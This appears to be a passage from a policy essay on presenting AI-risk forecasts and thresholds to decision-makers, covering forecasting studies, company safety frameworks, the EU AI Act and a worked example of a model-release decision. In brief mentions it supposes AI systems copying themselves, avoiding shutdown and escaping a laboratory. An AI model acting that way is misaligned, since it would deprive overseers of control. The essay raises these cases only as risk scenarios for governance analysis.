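An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, looked for the assumptions behind such forecasts. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

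Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

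The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They estimated that even a question of this quality would close only about 5% of the gap.

Changing the question narrowed the gap far more. For 2100, the worried group's estimate had been more than 160 times the sceptics'. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including very low well-being and major falls in population, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The study changed the period and the list of outcomes together, so it cannot show which mattered more. A minister who heard only one set of estimates would think the groups either had almost nothing in common or nearly agreed, depending on which set it was.

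The study had 22 participants, some recommended by the funder's staff, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Its forecasts also predate today's models. Its reporting still comes close to plural and conditional advice, because a reader who thinks historical change is mostly gradual can see which estimate goes with that view and what evidence would count against it.

### Whether a weak number is better than none

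In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say they think governments should ignore estimates of the chance of extinction by AI. They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. No past event much resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't count past cases as insurers do with car crashes. They also have no theory of how AI and its regulation will develop that compares with the physics astronomers use, along with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts, to work out the chance of a huge one. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

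A good track record does not solve this, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because a forecaster who predicts elections well may still grossly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. But such events hardly affect anyone's average score, so under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

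They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a government that bans open release of AI models burdens people who could reasonably reject the risk estimate behind the ban. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to private companies using forecasts, or to forecasts of nearer milestones.

In reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people check who predicts AI progress well, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that also builds quantitative models of AI risk, make the related argument that a company with no stated maximum acceptable risk still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders can hardly examine it. A stated limit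 also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes it.

The same is true of governments that decide against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast without a number. One reader of their essay asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. That objection seems fair, because their rule tests a policy only at the low end of the range.

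The case for quantifying AI risk is much better when policymakers use the number to explain a decision than when experts present it as a finding. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that stating "the risk is 3%" as an expert finding gives the estimate more authority than the evidence can support. But if policymakers say "We chose this policy because we think the risk is above 3%", the public can see their assumption and challenge it.

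A probability can still hide how much evidence lies behind it, as Keynes noticed. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance. The implied probability is

p = C/(C + N)

An expert who assigns 0.25 to a catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and 0 to ignorance claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe unlikely. An expert who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 claims to know almost nothing. If the weight on ignorance is left out, both answers imply a 25% probability of catastrophe.

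Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could have been equally certain that a catastrophe would happen. The sceptics' 0.1% fits a C of 0.0005 and an N of 0.4995, and the worried group's 25% fits the same C with an N of 0.0015, so they would have disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups whether this was so, but the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for one.

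This method also has framing problems. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen, and 85% and 80% certain that it won't. One standard rule for combining their judgments gives 4.2% certainty of a catastrophe and no ignorance, while another gives 3% certainty and 29% ignorance. But a policymaker can ask how strong the evidence is on each side without using the mathematics, and the answers would make any probability easier to interpret.

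### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. More than a hundred experts contributed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, describes how the report sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The report also sets out an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in poor rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm.

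The report does not recommend specific policies. This separates appraisal from commitment, as Stirling would want, and probably made it easier for contributors with different politics to work together. But declining to recommend policies does not by itself open up a question. Advisers could instead give conditional advice, showing a government that prefers early action which rules are easiest to undo, and a government that prefers to wait which warning signs should prompt it to act.

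Its treatment of disagreement has a similar gap. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. Reporting these views separately is better than negotiating an average, but the report's sentence leaves out the assumptions behind each view, so readers cannot judge between them. The 2023 forecasting study was far smaller but more useful on this point.

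According to Xavier, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaves the pace of AI progress more open. Its scenarios up to 2030 range from a plateau to acceleration, and it says current evidence cannot rule out any of them. A ministry can test a plan against each scenario. But the OECD attaches no probabilities, so the scenarios don't help the ministry decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

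### Company thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that base decisions on test results. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. These frameworks generally use a pair of thresholds. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must show that its safeguards meet a matching standard, and otherwise it should hold the model back. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack until its filters stop 99% of such requests.

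This is conditional advice in one sense, because outsiders know in advance what should follow from a test result. But the reasoning behind the thresholds is hidden. Deciding that 99% is enough and 98% is not depends on how many attacks the company is prepared to accept and whose losses it counts.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way of measuring them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining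 why.

These scores are based on documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. The criteria come from a framework that some of the same researchers helped write, and scoring involves judgement. The review dates from December 2025, and companies revise their policies. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low marks can't all come from impossible standards.

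The law may discourage companies from being more exact. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of it. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a company had broken a commitment to "no more than ten additional serious attacks a year" than one to "acceptable risk". Regulators who want companies to disclose their assumptions could require all of them to give a number, so that candid companies are no longer at a disadvantage.

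### Laws that need a yes or no

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include software for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Limited-risk systems must meet some transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate minimal-risk ones.

According to Fry, the maker of a high-risk system must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how likely they are in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The system goes through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The maker then registers it in an EU database, signs a declaration and can start selling it. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

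This process reduces a lot of open-ended appraisal to a signed declaration. The tiers are a defensible form of closing down because elected legislators debated them in public. But a hiring tool can pass under the definition of fairness its maker used when it would have failed under another, and a rejected applicant could not learn from the declaration alone which definition that was.

In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026), lists it among three major bills before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

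Such a regulator would have to say yes or no, and there is nothing wrong with that when a decision has to be made. It could still publish the alternative assumptions that would have reversed its answer, much as a court publishes a dissent. A company would then know what to improve, and critics could challenge the specific judgement they reject.

Even with better reporting, regulators who approve AI systems before release can miss flaws. White and Lidskog recount how a student trained a model to pick out photographs of animals, but it learned to look for blurred backgrounds, because photographers often blur the background to make an animal stand out. A regulator who tested it on similar photographs would have seen an excellent score and approved it. More testing before release would help only up to a point, because it takes time and money and trained networks are very hard to interpret. White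 and Lidskog therefore want the places that use AI to have measures that contain the damage when it fails unexpectedly.

### Planning without an agreed forecast

Some recent proposals try to make commitments conditional. Xavier suggests that public bodies make plans that would work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. These bodies would decide in advance which patterns of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access or the suspension of a system, and they would review the arrangements every three or six months.

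*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on robust decision making, in which analysts test a plan against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. Mengesha argues that company frameworks control individual releases well but prepare badly for incidents that involve several organisations. For instance, no current framework specifies who should do what if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but could not improve itself.

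Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and how. People who disagree about how likely an event is can often still say what they would do about it, so a registry could make progress even if attempts at a joint forecast stalled.

Neither proposal has been tried. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them room to bargain. False alarms would weaken support for the scheme. Somebody also has to choose the scenarios and triggers. A trigger that counts cyberattacks will not detect a gradual loss of jobs, however often officials review it.

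### One release decision, reported twice

Suppose a company has finished a model that is good at repairing software but could also help criminals break into networks. The company can publish the weights, offer the model only on its own servers, or hold it back for a year. Suppose also that publishing would bring users $300 million of benefits in the first year, and hosting $200 million.

Publishing would also lead to some number of extra serious attacks, N, compared with the models that people can already download. Hosting would lead to a fifth as many, because the company could spot abuse and close accounts. The company's policy allows publication if N is below 20, and its own testers estimate 10. Its safety team could send the board this report:

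> The model is below our threshold for serious cyber risk. We recommend publishing the weights.

The board would not learn that an outside security firm had estimated 40 attacks. Nor would it learn that the team had costed each attack at $10 million, which covers the victims' own losses but leaves out harm to other people, such as patients whose operations a hospital has to cancel. Counting that harm would raise the cost to $40 million. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are:

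| Extra attacks if published | Cost of each attack | Publish | Host | Hold back | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $10 million | 200 | 180 | 0 | Publish |
| 40 | $10 million | −100 | 120 | 0 | Host |
| 10 | $40 million | −100 | 120 | 0 | Host |
| 40 | $40 million | −1,300 | −120 | 0 | Hold back |

At $10 million an attack, publishing is worth 300 − 10N and hosting 200 − 2N, so publishing is better when N is below 12.5 and hosting is better than holding back when N is below 100. At $40 million, those thresholds fall to about 3 and 25. With these figures the team could write a different report:

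> If you count only the victims' own losses, the best choice is to publish the weights if you expect up to 12 extra attacks a year, host the model if you expect 13 to 100, and hold it back if you expect more. If you also count harm to other people, the limits fall to 3 attacks for publishing and 25 for hosting. Our testers expect 10 attacks and the outside firm expects 40. They disagree mainly about how many criminals would switch to this model, and a few months of hosting should give us better evidence. Which harms to count is the board's decision. There may also be effects none of us has thought of, and we could switch off a hosted model but not recall published weights.

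The longer report still helps a board that wants one answer. In every row of the table, hosting comes within $120 million of the best option, while publishing falls short by as much as $1.3 billion. A cautious board could therefore choose hosting without deciding whose estimate is right. But that choice depends on which rows the table includes. If 200 attacks were a reasonable estimate and the board counted harm to other people, hosting would lose $1.4 billion and holding back would be safer.

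The board votes to host the model for six months. It decides to count harm to people other than the victims, and records that it will consider publishing the weights only if evidence from hosting lowers the estimate to 3 attacks or fewer. A software firm that wanted the weights at once can see that the company's own testers, who estimated 10 attacks, would have supported immediate publication if the board had counted only the victims' losses.
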